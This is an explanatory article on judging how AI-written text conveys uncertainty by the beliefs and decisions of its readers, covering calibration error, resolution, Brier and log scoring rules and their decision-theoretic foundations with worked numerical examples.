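# Judging how AI text communicates uncertainty by its readers' beliefs and decisions

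## What does it mean to judge an AI answer by its readers' beliefs and decisions?

Reader-based evaluation measures how well an AI system communicates uncertainty. The evaluator gives the system's text to readers, who may be people or AI models standing in for people, and asks how likely they think particular claims are or what they would do in response. The text scores well if the readers' probabilities are accurate when checked against the facts, or if their decisions lead to good outcomes. The alternative is to grade the wording directly, for instance by checking whether "probably" and "I am not sure" appear where the system was unsure.

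The approach uses tools from two older fields, forecast evaluation and decision theory. Meteorologists have long checked probability forecasts of rain against the weather that followed, and from the 1950s statisticians developed a theory of how to score such forecasts. Decision theory describes how a person with given beliefs should act. Researchers now apply both to large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. These models can state false things as fluently and confidently as true ones, and people act on what they read.

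### From query to payoff

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model's text affects a reader's decisions and their outcomes. For example, a doctor asks a model for a clinical note on a patient and later has to judge which condition the patient has. After reading the note, the doctor gives Condition A a probability of 20% and Condition B a probability of 80%. These are reader beliefs, the probabilities a reader assigns to answers or claims after reading the text. The doctor then picks a treatment, and whether it helps depends on which condition the patient has.

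If *x* is the question and *z* the text, the reader's belief is *f*(*x*, *z*), where *f* is called the reader function and differs from one reader to the next. How the doctor acts on the belief depends on the decision task, which consists of a set of actions *a*, a set of possible outcomes *y*, and a payoff *u*(*a*, *y*) for each pair. The best response is the action with the highest expected payoff under the belief, which is the sum over *y* of *f*(*x*, *z*)<sub>*y*</sub> · *u*(*a*, *y*).

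*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses a weather example to show how beliefs affect decisions. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and having none in the rain has a loss of 0.9. For someone who believes in rain with probability *p*, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − *p*) from carrying the umbrella and 0.9 × *p* from leaving it at home. Carrying it therefore has the lower expected loss once *p* passes 0.1, which is the action threshold. A forecast that moves this person from 0.05 to 0.15 changes their decision, but they would carry the umbrella both before and after a forecast that moves them from 0.30 to 0.60.

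In this chain, the text can affect the payoff only through the reader's belief. Band and colleagues assume that, given the question, the true answer does not depend on the text, so the patient has the same disease whatever the note contains. This assumption is safe for diagnoses and trivia, but less safe for predictions of events that readers can cause or prevent by acting on the prediction.

Because of this chain, a confident error also does more damage than an ordinary one. If the model cannot determine the diagnosis but names one anyway, the doctor treats the wrong condition without doubting it. A refusal to answer avoids that but gives the doctor no possibilities to weigh. A note that puts Condition A at 60% and mentions B and C as possibilities lets the doctor weigh all three, even though the model has no more information than in the other two cases.

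An evaluator can measure readers' beliefs or the payoffs from their decisions. Readers ultimately care about payoffs, but measuring them requires following people from a text to a real decision and then to its result, which Band and colleagues consider impractical for training a model. Beliefs are much easier to collect because the evaluator only has to ask for them, and a proper scoring rule rewards readers for reporting them truthfully.

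### Three kinds of confidence

Reader belief is easy to confuse with the model's own confidence and with the confidence its words express. The model's own confidence is a probability that researchers extract from its internal workings, typically from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Expressed confidence is the confidence stated in the text, either as a percentage or in a phrase such as "I am fairly sure".

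Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, illustrate the difference with a made-up multiple-choice question. The model assigns option C an internal probability of 0.46, picks it, and writes an explanation. A person who reads the explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95, but the right answer is A. The reader never sees the model's internal probability, and most users of real systems don't either.

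The confidence a model states can differ from its internal confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 openly available models to answer questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. On the eight tasks with fixed answer options, they compared each rating with the probability the model internally gave its answer. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, on a scale where 1 would be perfect agreement. They do not treat the internal probability as the truth, since it is often wrong about the model's accuracy too. The weak correlation therefore shows that the two signals differ, but not which one a reader should prefer.

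In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), four models answered questions, reported their confidence in each answer, and then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their reported confidence predicted that decision substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

Readers can also misread how much confidence a model's words express. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, from 0 for "impossible" through 0.50 for "tossup" to 0.99 for "definite". They then used these values to score the hedges of two language models. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight pairings of model and question set, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school-level maths problems. They also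 fitted a value to each phrase from how often answers containing it were correct, and these values differed substantially from the human ones. "Possible", for example, tended to go with less uncertainty in a model's answer than people take the word to express. A person who reads a model's hedges in the ordinary way will thus often misjudge how likely an answer is to be right, even when the hedges help separate right answers from wrong ones.

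Ordinary readers also interpret the same statement differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence a statement conveys as a distribution over readers, with one parameter for the average belief and another for how closely readers agree, though the raters behind its dictionary of hedges were language models. How closely readers agree can affect how many of them act, even when the average belief is the same. Suppose one sentence leaves all ten of its readers with a belief of 0.70, while another leaves five readers at 0.95 and five at 0.45. The average is 0.70 in both cases, but if acting is worthwhile only above 0.80, nobody acts on the first sentence and half the readers act on the second.

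Averages can hide differences in how readers interpret the same phrase. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences from paid annotators and kept only the 12,762 that fell within one standard deviation of the mean for each confidence level. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as full confidence for a sentence that declined to answer. Others may have come from attentive people who understood the phrase differently, and this kind of filter cannot separate the two.

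A score based on readers' beliefs and decisions depends on both how the model words its answer and how readers interpret it. This is useful because both affect what people end up believing, but a bad score doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have lacked information, its answer may have misstated the information it had, or readers may have misread a fair statement. Faithfulness, the match between an answer's wording and the model's own confidence, is a separate property, and an answer can score well without it.

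### Why long answers are hard to grade

The answer "Canberra, 80% sure" is easy to grade because it contains one probability and one claim, which is either right or wrong. Most answers from AI systems are not this simple. For example, a model trained by Band and colleagues wrote a one-paragraph biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne. The biography gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and 50% that he had designed cars for certain other teams. It also included a statement that the model did not know whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Neither a single probability nor the word "correct" can describe the whole paragraph.

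One response is to split the text into parts. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) treats a long answer as a set of atomic claims, each of which can be checked separately and has its own confidence and truth value. *LoVeC* (2025) attaches confidence to sentences, and notes that other work attaches it to claims or whole passages. A sentence that gets the birth year right and the birthplace wrong is only partly correct, so *LoVeC* scores factuality by degree, from 0 to 1. Calibration has a clear meaning for outcomes that either happen or don't, as *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (2025) points out, but measures for outcomes of graded quality still need work.

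Even when an answer divides cleanly into parts, a model's confidence may not show which parts are likely to be wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with long outputs and exactly one right result, such as multiplying matrices, and marked every entry separately. Within a single output, the models' confidence often did little better than chance at distinguishing correct entries from incorrect ones. Errors also came in runs. Where 15% of the earlier entries were wrong, later ones were right only about half the time. These tasks are artificial, and the results may differ for prose. But they suggest that a model cannot always place hedges well by relying on its confidence in each claim.

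Readers do not divide a text neatly into claims either. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 young daily chatbot users think aloud while reading AI-written biographies and explanations of events and scientific topics, and highlight whatever seemed doubtful. The highlights ranged from single words to whole passages. One reader doubted the text because two statements conflicted, with something observed in 1054 but "first detected" in 1968. The same reader said elsewhere that they weren't sure whether they were unsure. The group was small, but it ran into a general difficulty, which is that a long text raises more doubts than a reader has time to check.

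Finally, readers can use the text after the occasion for which it was written. Someone who reads the Byrne biography may later want to know where he was born or whether he worked for Ferrari, or may never need any of it.

Reader-based evaluation assesses what readers believe after reading a text, rather than whether the text itself is calibrated. The evaluator picks a question that the text bears on and asks what a reader now believes about it. However long or complicated the text, that belief is an ordinary probability, so the theory of forecasting applies to it directly. Band and colleagues formally define calibration for long texts in terms of such beliefs. Every result, however, depends on the readers who took part and the questions the evaluator picked.

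### Calibration, calibration error and resolution

Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies. If readers give each of 20 claims a 70% chance of being true, and 14 are true, their beliefs about those claims are calibrated. Only a collection of beliefs can have this property. Gopalan and Hu note that two perfectly calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% chances of rain for the same day without contradicting each other, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

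Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a set of beliefs falls short of calibration. The evaluator sorts the beliefs into bins of similar size, takes the gap between average belief and share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of claims in it:

ECE = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> (*n*<sub>*m*</sub> / *n*) · |share true in bin *m* − average belief in bin *m*|

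Suppose readers assign a probability of 0.80 to 10 claims, of which 6 are true, and 0.60 to 30 claims, of which 18 are true. The gap between belief and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is (10/40) × 0.20 = 0.05. This is reader ECE, because it is computed from readers' beliefs, whereas most work on language models computes ECE from the model's own or stated confidence.

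Resolution is how far beliefs separate claims that turn out true from claims that turn out false. In *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, Pohle (2020) describes resolution as the information content of a forecast and calibration as freedom from systematic mistakes. This division goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Another says 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest, and it rains on 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. This forecaster is also calibrated but has a resolution of 0.09, the average squared distance of 0.8 and 0.2 from 0.5. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) observes that the overall frequency of an event is always a calibrated forecast of it, though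 it gives little information.

Real systems can also do better on one of these properties and worse on the other. Tao and colleagues converted several models' hedges into the probabilities readers would take them to mean, and compared these with the truth on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.48 against 0.30 for the Qwen3-235B model, so its wording was more misleading on average. But it was much better at signalling which answers to trust. Counting refusals as zero confidence, a correct answer from GPT-5-mini carried more confidence than an incorrect one about 76% of the time, compared with 51% for Qwen3, which is about chance. Amit and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models trained to reason at length with otherwise identical models. The reasoning versions had a much lower ECE because they were more accurate, but their confidence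 was worse at ranking correct parts of answers above incorrect ones.

### One hundred claims

To see how this applies to choosing between answers, suppose an AI makes 100 claims of two kinds. Fifty are of a kind that is true 90% of the time, and 50 are of a kind that is true 50% of the time. On average, 45 of the first kind and 25 of the second are true, or 70 in all. Suppose also that the AI can tell the two kinds apart and that readers take its words as intended. It could write these claims in four ways.

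It can assert every claim plainly, and readers then give each one a 0.95 probability of being true. Since 70% of the claims are true, the reader ECE is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Readers are slightly too sure of the strong claims and far too sure of the weak ones, and the text gives them no way to tell which are which.

An AI can put the same "probably" on every claim, leading readers to believe each one at 0.70. If exactly 70% of the claims are true, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, even though readers trust the strong claims too little, by 0.20, and the weak claims too much, by the same amount. The ECE misses these errors because both kinds of claim fall in the same bin, where the errors cancel.

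It can instead hedge the weak claims more than the strong ones, so that readers assign a probability of 0.90 to the strong claims and 0.50 to the weak ones. Each group is true as often as readers expect, so the ECE is again 0.

Uniform and graded hedging therefore tie on calibration, although only graded hedging lets a reader see which 50 claims to rely on. Band and colleagues raise the same concern about their own measure, because a model that always expressed confidence equal to its average accuracy would get a perfect ECE. Calibration can show that the plain style is misleading, but it cannot rank the other two.

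The fourth way of writing is to delete the 50 weaker claims and keep the rest. ECE over the remaining claims doesn't measure the effect of this deletion, because readers still hold some belief about the matters the text no longer mentions. To compare deletion with hedging, we need to know what those beliefs are and how much harm results if they are wrong.

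## How is a reader's belief scored, and how does a decision become a score?

A scoring rule turns a reader's belief and the truth into a number. An evaluator can then say how bad a wrong belief is, and can average the result over many claims and readers. Researchers usually write the two best-known rules as losses, where lower is better. If the reader gives a claim the probability *p*, and *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, then

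Brier loss = (*p* − *y*)²

log loss = −ln *p* if the claim is true, −ln(1 − *p*) if it is false

A reader who gives a claim a probability of 0.80 has a Brier loss of 0.04 and a log loss of 0.22 if the claim is true. If it is false, the losses are 0.64 and 1.61.

Both rules are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by stating a probability other than the one they hold, and strictly proper if they would always expect a worse one. Some natural-looking rules are not proper, including the absolute error, |*p* − *y*|. A person who believes a claim at 0.70 and says so expects an absolute error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but would expect only 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Readers paid by absolute error would therefore have an incentive to exaggerate their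 confidence.

### Why honesty minimises the Brier loss

Let *q* be the probability a person really holds and *p* the one they state. They expect the claim to be true with probability *q*, for a loss of (1 − *p*)², and false with probability 1 − *q*, for a loss of *p*². The expected loss is therefore

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The person cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), which reflects how uncertain the claim is. The other term, (*p* − *q*)², is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so only stating *q* minimises the loss, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

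The same algebra holds if *q* is a frequency. If 70% of a group of claims are true, readers who give each claim a probability of 0.95 lose 0.25² = 0.0625 more per claim than readers who give 0.70.

For the log loss, stating *p* instead of *q* raises the expected loss by *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is also zero only when *p* = *q*.

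### From the Weather Bureau to a general theory

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the squared score while working at the US Weather Bureau. The problem was that forecasters could improve their marks by "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecasts will score well than to predict the weather. Brier called this hedging, and forecasters still use the word for stating something other than what they believe. In writing about AI text, a hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt, and that doubt may be honest.

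Brier's formula adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so for rain or no rain it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale used here. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives ten daily forecasts, it rains on three of the days, and the forecasts score 0.19. Saying 30% every day would have scored 0.42, the best possible score for a constant forecast.

Summing over outcomes also lets the score handle questions with several possible answers. Suppose a patient has Condition A, and two doctors both gave it a probability of 0.60. One split the remaining 0.40 evenly between B and C, and the other put it all on B. The first doctor's Brier score is 0.24 and the second's is 0.32. Their log loss is the same, because it depends only on the probability given to the true answer.

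In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote a paper about buying forecasts. His first task, as he recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik (McCarthy, 1981), was to find a way of paying a weatherman that would lead him to reveal his actual probabilities. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy's paper characterised the proper scoring rules for any finite list of outcomes. The paper also contained an error in the case of exactly two kinds of weather, and McCarthy admitted in the letter that he had never understood it. In 1971 Leonard Savage made proper scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery gave Savage's result a rigorous form and extended the theory well beyond finite lists of outcomes, in a report that they published as a journal article in 2007.

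For a yes-or-no claim, one can draw the result. Take a curve *G* over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends upwards everywhere, which mathematicians call strictly convex. When a reader states *p*, draw the straight line that touches the curve at *p*. The reader's score, with higher now better, is the height of this line at 1 if the claim is true and its height at 0 if it is false:

*S*(*p*, *y*) = *G*(*p*) + (*y* − *p*) · *G*′(*p*)

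Here *G*′(*p*) is the slope of the curve at *p*, and *y* is again 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

If the reader's real probability is *q*, the expected score is the height of the line at *q*. A line that touches such a curve at one point lies below it everywhere else, so the reader gets the highest expected score only by stating *q*. The theorem also includes the converse, that every strictly proper rule, apart from some irregular cases, comes from a curve of this kind. For example, the curve *G*(*p*) = *p*² − *p* gives the negative of the Brier loss. If the curve has straight stretches, the rule is still proper but not strictly proper, because all the beliefs along a stretch share one line.

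### Scoring the hundred claims

Take again the hundred claims, of which 50 are of a kind that is true 90% of the time and 50 of a kind that is true 50% of the time. For three of the AI's ways of writing them, the average losses are:

| Style | Reader beliefs | Brier loss | Log loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | 0.95 for all | 0.2725 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Uniform hedging | 0.70 for all | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
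| Graded hedging | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Under plain assertion, the Brier loss is 0.05² on each of the 70 true claims and 0.95² on each of the 30 false ones, for an average of 0.2725. Graded hedging has an average loss of 0.09 on the strong claims and 0.25 on the weak ones, or 0.17 overall. Both styles of hedging have an expected calibration error of zero, but their Brier and log losses differ. Plain assertion has the lowest absolute error, so training a model to minimise absolute error would teach it to sound sure of everything.

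Where the differences come from is easier to see after splitting the Brier loss. Sort the beliefs into bins, so that all claims in a bin share one belief *p*, and let *r* be the share of them that are true. By the algebra of the proof, the average loss in the bin is (*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*). Averaging over bins and rearranging gives

Brier loss = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is here the average of the squared gaps (*p* − *r*)², whereas ECE averages the gaps without squaring them. Resolution is the average squared distance of *r* from the overall share of true claims. Uncertainty depends only on that overall share, and with 70% true it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every style. The three losses are then:

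- plain assertion: 0.0625 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.2725
- uniform hedging: 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21
- graded hedging: 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17

Going from plain assertion to uniform hedging removes the calibration error, and going on to graded hedging adds resolution.

Because the Brier loss is the sum of the two parts, a gain in one can offset a fault in the other. Suppose the AI hedges its weak claims more than its strong ones, but readers give the hedges too little weight and end up at 0.99 for the strong claims and 0.75 for the weak ones. They are overconfident about both, with a reader ECE of 0.17. Yet their Brier loss is 0.205, slightly better than the 0.21 of the perfectly calibrated readers who saw "probably" on every claim.

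In *Calibeating* (2023), Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart divide forecasting into two tasks, sorting cases into bins and labelling each bin with a probability. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who is always right and one who says 50% every day both label their bins correctly, but only the first separates rainy days from dry ones. *Calibeating* gives their Brier scores as 0 and 1/4. An AI text sorts claims by wording some differently from others, and its readers assign the probabilities. An evaluator who knows how often claims with each wording turned out to be true can correct inaccurate probabilities afterwards, but this correction cannot separate claims that the text worded alike.

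Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that the loss under any proper rule, not just the squared one, divides into a calibration part and a refinement part. Refinement is the loss that would remain if every bin had the right label. In the hundred claims, the log loss of plain assertion includes a calibration error of 0.32, and graded hedging gains 0.10 from resolution. As the squared calibration error approaches zero, the calibration part also approaches zero under every bounded proper rule. But there is no such guarantee for refinement, and two sets of perfectly calibrated forecasts can rank in opposite orders under different rules.

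The AI's remaining option was to delete the weak claims, which the evaluator can score by what readers then believe about the missing information. Suppose readers give the 50 strong claims a probability of 0.90. If they would give the deleted claims 0.50 without seeing them, deletion ties with graded hedging at an average loss of 0.17. But a deleted claim may concern a birthplace or a date, with many possible answers, and a reader who is told nothing about it might give the right one only 0.10. The average loss is then 0.25, worse than hedging everything alike.

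### When an AI writes the text and a person holds the belief

The classical theory has one forecaster, who both holds a probability and states it. In reader-based evaluation the AI holds *q*, the reader holds *f*(*x*, *z*), and the text *z* lies between them. Propriety then helps in two places. An evaluator who pays readers by a proper score gives them a reason to report what they actually believe. And if the developer scores the AI by its readers' beliefs, the expected Brier loss of a text, given what the model knows, is

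(*f*(*x*, *z*) − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The AI can change only *f*(*x*, *z*), by choosing its words. Its best text is the one that moves the reader's belief to *q*, if such a text exists. Overstating the case would move the belief past *q*, and needless caution would leave it short of *q*.

Sometimes no text can bring the reader's belief to the model's probability, *q*. A reader may distrust machines or ignore small differences in wording, so that only a few beliefs are within reach. Suppose *q* is 0.80 and the model's text can only bring the reader to 0.95 or 0.60. The expected Brier loss is lower at 0.95, which is 0.15 from *q*, than at 0.60, which is 0.20 away. The expected log loss is lower at 0.60, where it is 0.09 above its minimum, compared with 0.14 at 0.95. Every strictly proper rule gives its best expected score at *q*, but two such rules can rank other beliefs differently.

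Variation in readers' beliefs also adds to the loss. Averaged over readers, the expected Brier loss is the squared distance from their average belief to *q*, plus the variance of their beliefs, plus *q*(1 − *q*). If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, a sentence that leaves every reader at 0.70 has an expected loss of 0.21. One that leaves half at 0.95 and half at 0.45 has an expected loss of 0.2725, although the average belief is still 0.70. The AI therefore has a reason to choose wording that readers interpret the same way.

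The formula does not account for readers who know things the model does not, because it treats the reader's belief as fixed by the question and the text. A doctor who has examined the patient will also draw on the examination, and will tend to give the disease a higher probability when it is present and a lower one when it is absent. Moving every such doctor to the model's *q* would discard that knowledge and raise the loss. The best text for these readers presents the model's evidence so that they can combine it with their own.

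A proper loss doesn't guarantee that *q* is a good probability. If a model assigns 0.90 to claims that are true half the time and conveys that perfectly, its readers' average loss per claim is 0.16 higher than if they had believed 0.50. The loss also doesn't depend on how the text led the reader to *q*, so an AI whose readers discount everything it says could lower their loss by sounding surer than it is.

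### What happens when a reader is certain and wrong

The Brier loss on a yes-or-no claim never exceeds 1, while the log loss has no upper limit. If a reader gives a true claim a probability of 0.10, the Brier loss is 0.81 and the log loss is 2.3. At 0.01 the losses are 0.98 and 4.6, and at 0.001 they are 0.998 and 6.9. At zero the Brier loss is 1 and the log loss is infinite.

The infinite penalty can be defended, because under the rules of probability someone who gives a claim zero probability can never come to believe it, however strong the evidence, and should accept a bet against it at any odds. But a participant in an evaluation who types 0 may only mean "I doubt it". If the claim is true, that one answer makes the text's average loss infinite, whatever the other participants believed. The unbounded penalty is also why Foster and Hart leave the logarithmic rule out of their general results,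 which hold only for bounded scores.

A common remedy is to move extreme answers inwards, for instance by treating 0 as 0.01. The average log loss then depends on where the evaluator sets the limit. If 2% of answers are zeros on true claims, lowering the limit from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 0.09 to the average, which is nearly as large as the difference between uniform and graded hedging in the hundred claims. Someone comparing texts by log loss should report the limit and check whether the ranking stays the same with a different one.

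### From a payoff table to a score

So far the loss has come from a formula. It can come from a decision instead. Take any decision task with payoffs *u*(*a*, *y*), let *a*\*(*p*) be the best response to the belief *p*, and give the belief the score

*S*(*p*, *y*) = *u*(*a*\*(*p*), *y*)

The score is the payoff a reader gets from acting on the belief, once the truth is known, so higher is better. The rule is proper for any payoffs, meaning that if the claim is true with probability *q*, no belief has a higher expected score than *q* itself. A reader who believes *p* takes the action *a*\*(*p*), and its expected payoff under *q* cannot be higher than that of *a*\*(*q*), which is by definition the best action under *q*.

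Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a medical example. A doctor must decide whether a patient should have a biopsy, an invasive test for a disease. The payoffs are:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 |
| No biopsy | ε | ε |

Here ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It is the same in both columns because without a biopsy nobody finds out whether the disease was there. For a doctor who believes in the disease with probability *p*, a biopsy has an expected payoff of *p*, and leaving the patient alone has a payoff of ε. The action threshold is therefore ε. Scoring the belief by the best response gives

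- if *p* > ε: 1 when the disease is present, 0 when it is absent
- if *p* < ε: ε in either case

At exactly ε the doctor has no reason to prefer one action to the other.

If ε is 0.30 and patients' real chance of having the disease is 0.40, a doctor who believes the chance is 0.40 orders the biopsy, for an expected payoff of 0.40. A doctor who believes it is 0.95 after reading an overconfident AI note also orders the biopsy and gets the same expected payoff. A doctor who believes it is 0.20 does not order it and gets 0.30. Compared with the correct belief, the belief of 0.95 adds 0.30 to the expected Brier loss, while the belief of 0.20 adds only 0.04. In this decision, however, the belief of 0.95 does not reduce the expected payoff, while the belief of 0.20 reduces it by 0.10. If ε were 0.50, the value Guo and colleagues use in their demonstration on hospital records, the belief of 0.95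 would reduce the expected payoff by 0.10 and the belief of 0.20 would not reduce it.

The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because every belief on the same side of the threshold gets the same score. In Savage's terms, each action's expected payoff is a straight line over beliefs, and the curve *G* follows the highest line at each belief. For the biopsy, *G* equals ε up to the threshold and *p* above it. The biopsy score gives a reader no reason to distinguish 0.40 from 0.95, so an evaluator who wants readers to report precise beliefs needs a curve with no straight segments.

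Scoring doctors' beliefs this way is different from scoring their decisions. A doctor might put the probability at 0.40 and still decline the biopsy because they dislike invasive tests or make an arithmetic mistake. The payoff of that choice would then be lower than the score of the belief, and the difference measures how much the doctor lost by choosing badly. An evaluator needs to record both beliefs and decisions to tell whether a text misinformed its readers or whether they misused what they had learned.

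McCarthy's 1956 paper had already linked forecasts to payoffs. According to the letter to Shubik, the client wants the weatherman to make exactly the observations that the client would pay for, given how much the business could gain from better forecasts. The solution amounts to selling the weatherman the business, along with a fair side bet on the weather. As the owner, the weatherman would lose money from the business's bad decisions, and so would have every reason to find out what is worth knowing.

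A proper score can also be turned into a decision task. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) matches proper scores between 0 and 1 one-to-one with the scores induced by decision tasks with payoffs in that range. In the task built from a score, the available actions are the probabilities themselves and the payoff of naming one is its score, so the best response is to name one's own belief. Gopalan and Hu use a task of this kind with the payoff 1 − (*a* − *y*)², under which a reader who trusts miscalibrated probabilities loses exactly the squared calibration error.

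### From a score back to many decisions

Few people are ever paid for naming a probability. A second way of turning a score into decisions uses only choices between acting and not acting. Give a reader with the action threshold *t* this loss:

- *t* for acting on a false claim
- 1 − *t* for failing to act on a true one
- 0 otherwise

The biopsy decision has this form with *t* = ε if we count the payoff lost compared with knowing the truth. Missing the disease loses 1 − ε, and a needless biopsy loses ε. The umbrella decision also has this form, with *t* = 0.1. The belief *p* affects the loss, written *L*<sub>*t*</sub>, only through whether *p* reaches *t*.

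Mark Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that proper scores for yes-or-no claims are weighted mixtures of these threshold losses. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966. Apart from technical conditions and a constant, every proper loss equals

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *w*(*t*) *L*<sub>*t*</sub>(*p*, *y*) d*t*

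for some weights *w*(*t*) that are never negative, and every such mixture is proper. A task with two actions puts all its weight on one threshold. If a cheap scan were the doctor's best choice at middling beliefs, there would be two thresholds, one for ordering the scan and a higher one for the biopsy, and both would carry weight. The mixture is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight. The weight at *t* is also how sharply the curve *G* bends there, so the smooth curve behind the Brier score spreads its weight out and the biopsy's single corner concentrates it.

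The Brier loss weights every threshold by 2. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives this. When the claim is false, the reader wrongly acts at every threshold up to *p*, so the loss totals ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*p*</sup> 2*t* d*t* = *p*². When it is true, the reader wrongly holds back at every threshold above *p*, so the loss totals ∫<sub>*p*</sub><sup>1</sup> 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *p*)². The Brier loss is therefore twice the average loss of a population of readers who all best-respond and whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

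The hundred claims show what goes into that average. These are the losses per claim at four thresholds:

| Action threshold | Plain assertion | Uniform hedging | Graded hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.92 | 0.276 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

A reader with a threshold of 0.30 acts on every claim, whichever style the text uses. At 0.60, readers of the uniformly hedged text still act on every claim, while graded hedging keeps readers from acting on the weak ones. At 0.80, readers of the uniformly hedged text act on none of the claims and so lose the benefit of the strong ones. At 0.92, only readers of the plain assertions act. Averaging the losses from readers' decisions over all thresholds and doubling the result recovers the scores of 0.2725 for plain assertion, 0.21 for uniform hedging and 0.17 for graded hedging.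 Graded hedging is not worse than the others at any threshold here, but when two texts sort claims differently, each can be better at some thresholds.

For the log loss, the weight is 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)). When the claim is true, the factor 1 − *t* cancels and the integral becomes ∫<sub>*p*</sub><sup>1</sup> d*t*/*t* = −ln *p*. The same steps give −ln(1 − *p*) when the claim is false. The weight is 4 at a threshold of one half, about 11 at 0.90 and about 101 at 0.99. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes this as spreading the weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold. Thresholds between odds of 1 to 1 and 10 to 1 therefore get the same total weight as those between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. As a result, the log loss puts heavy weight on decisions in which one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

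This also explains why the logarithmic score's penalty can be infinite. A reader who gives a true claim zero probability fails to act at every threshold, even one in a million, where acting would have risked almost nothing. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the logarithmic weights have no finite total, and that near zero they grow faster than the range of thresholds shrinks.

The Brier score's even weighting of thresholds depends on a choice of units, which makes the two possible losses at each threshold add up to 1. If the evaluator instead fixed the loss from ignoring a true claim at 1 in every task, the loss from acting on a false claim would be *t*/(1 − *t*), and treating those tasks equally would put extra weight on high thresholds. Real stakes need not follow either pattern. Someone who asks whether two medicines are dangerous together has a low threshold for checking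 with a pharmacist and may have a life at stake, yet the Brier average gives that threshold no more weight than any other.

An evaluator who knows roughly which decisions readers face can choose the weights to match. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this for AI agents that state how likely they are to complete a task. It weights each threshold *t* in proportion to *t*<sup>α−1</sup>(1 − *t*)<sup>β−1</sup>, and α = β = 1 gives the Brier score. Changing α and β changes which mistakes matter most but leaves the score strictly proper. For example, α = 2 and β = 1 make the weight proportional to the threshold. With suitable scaling, the loss is then 2*p*³ for a false claim and 1 − 3*p*² + 2*p*³ for a true one, so a reader who is certain of a false claim gets a loss of 2, while one who is certain that a true claim is false gets a loss of 1. This would suit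 readers who lose more by acting on bad information than by missing good information.

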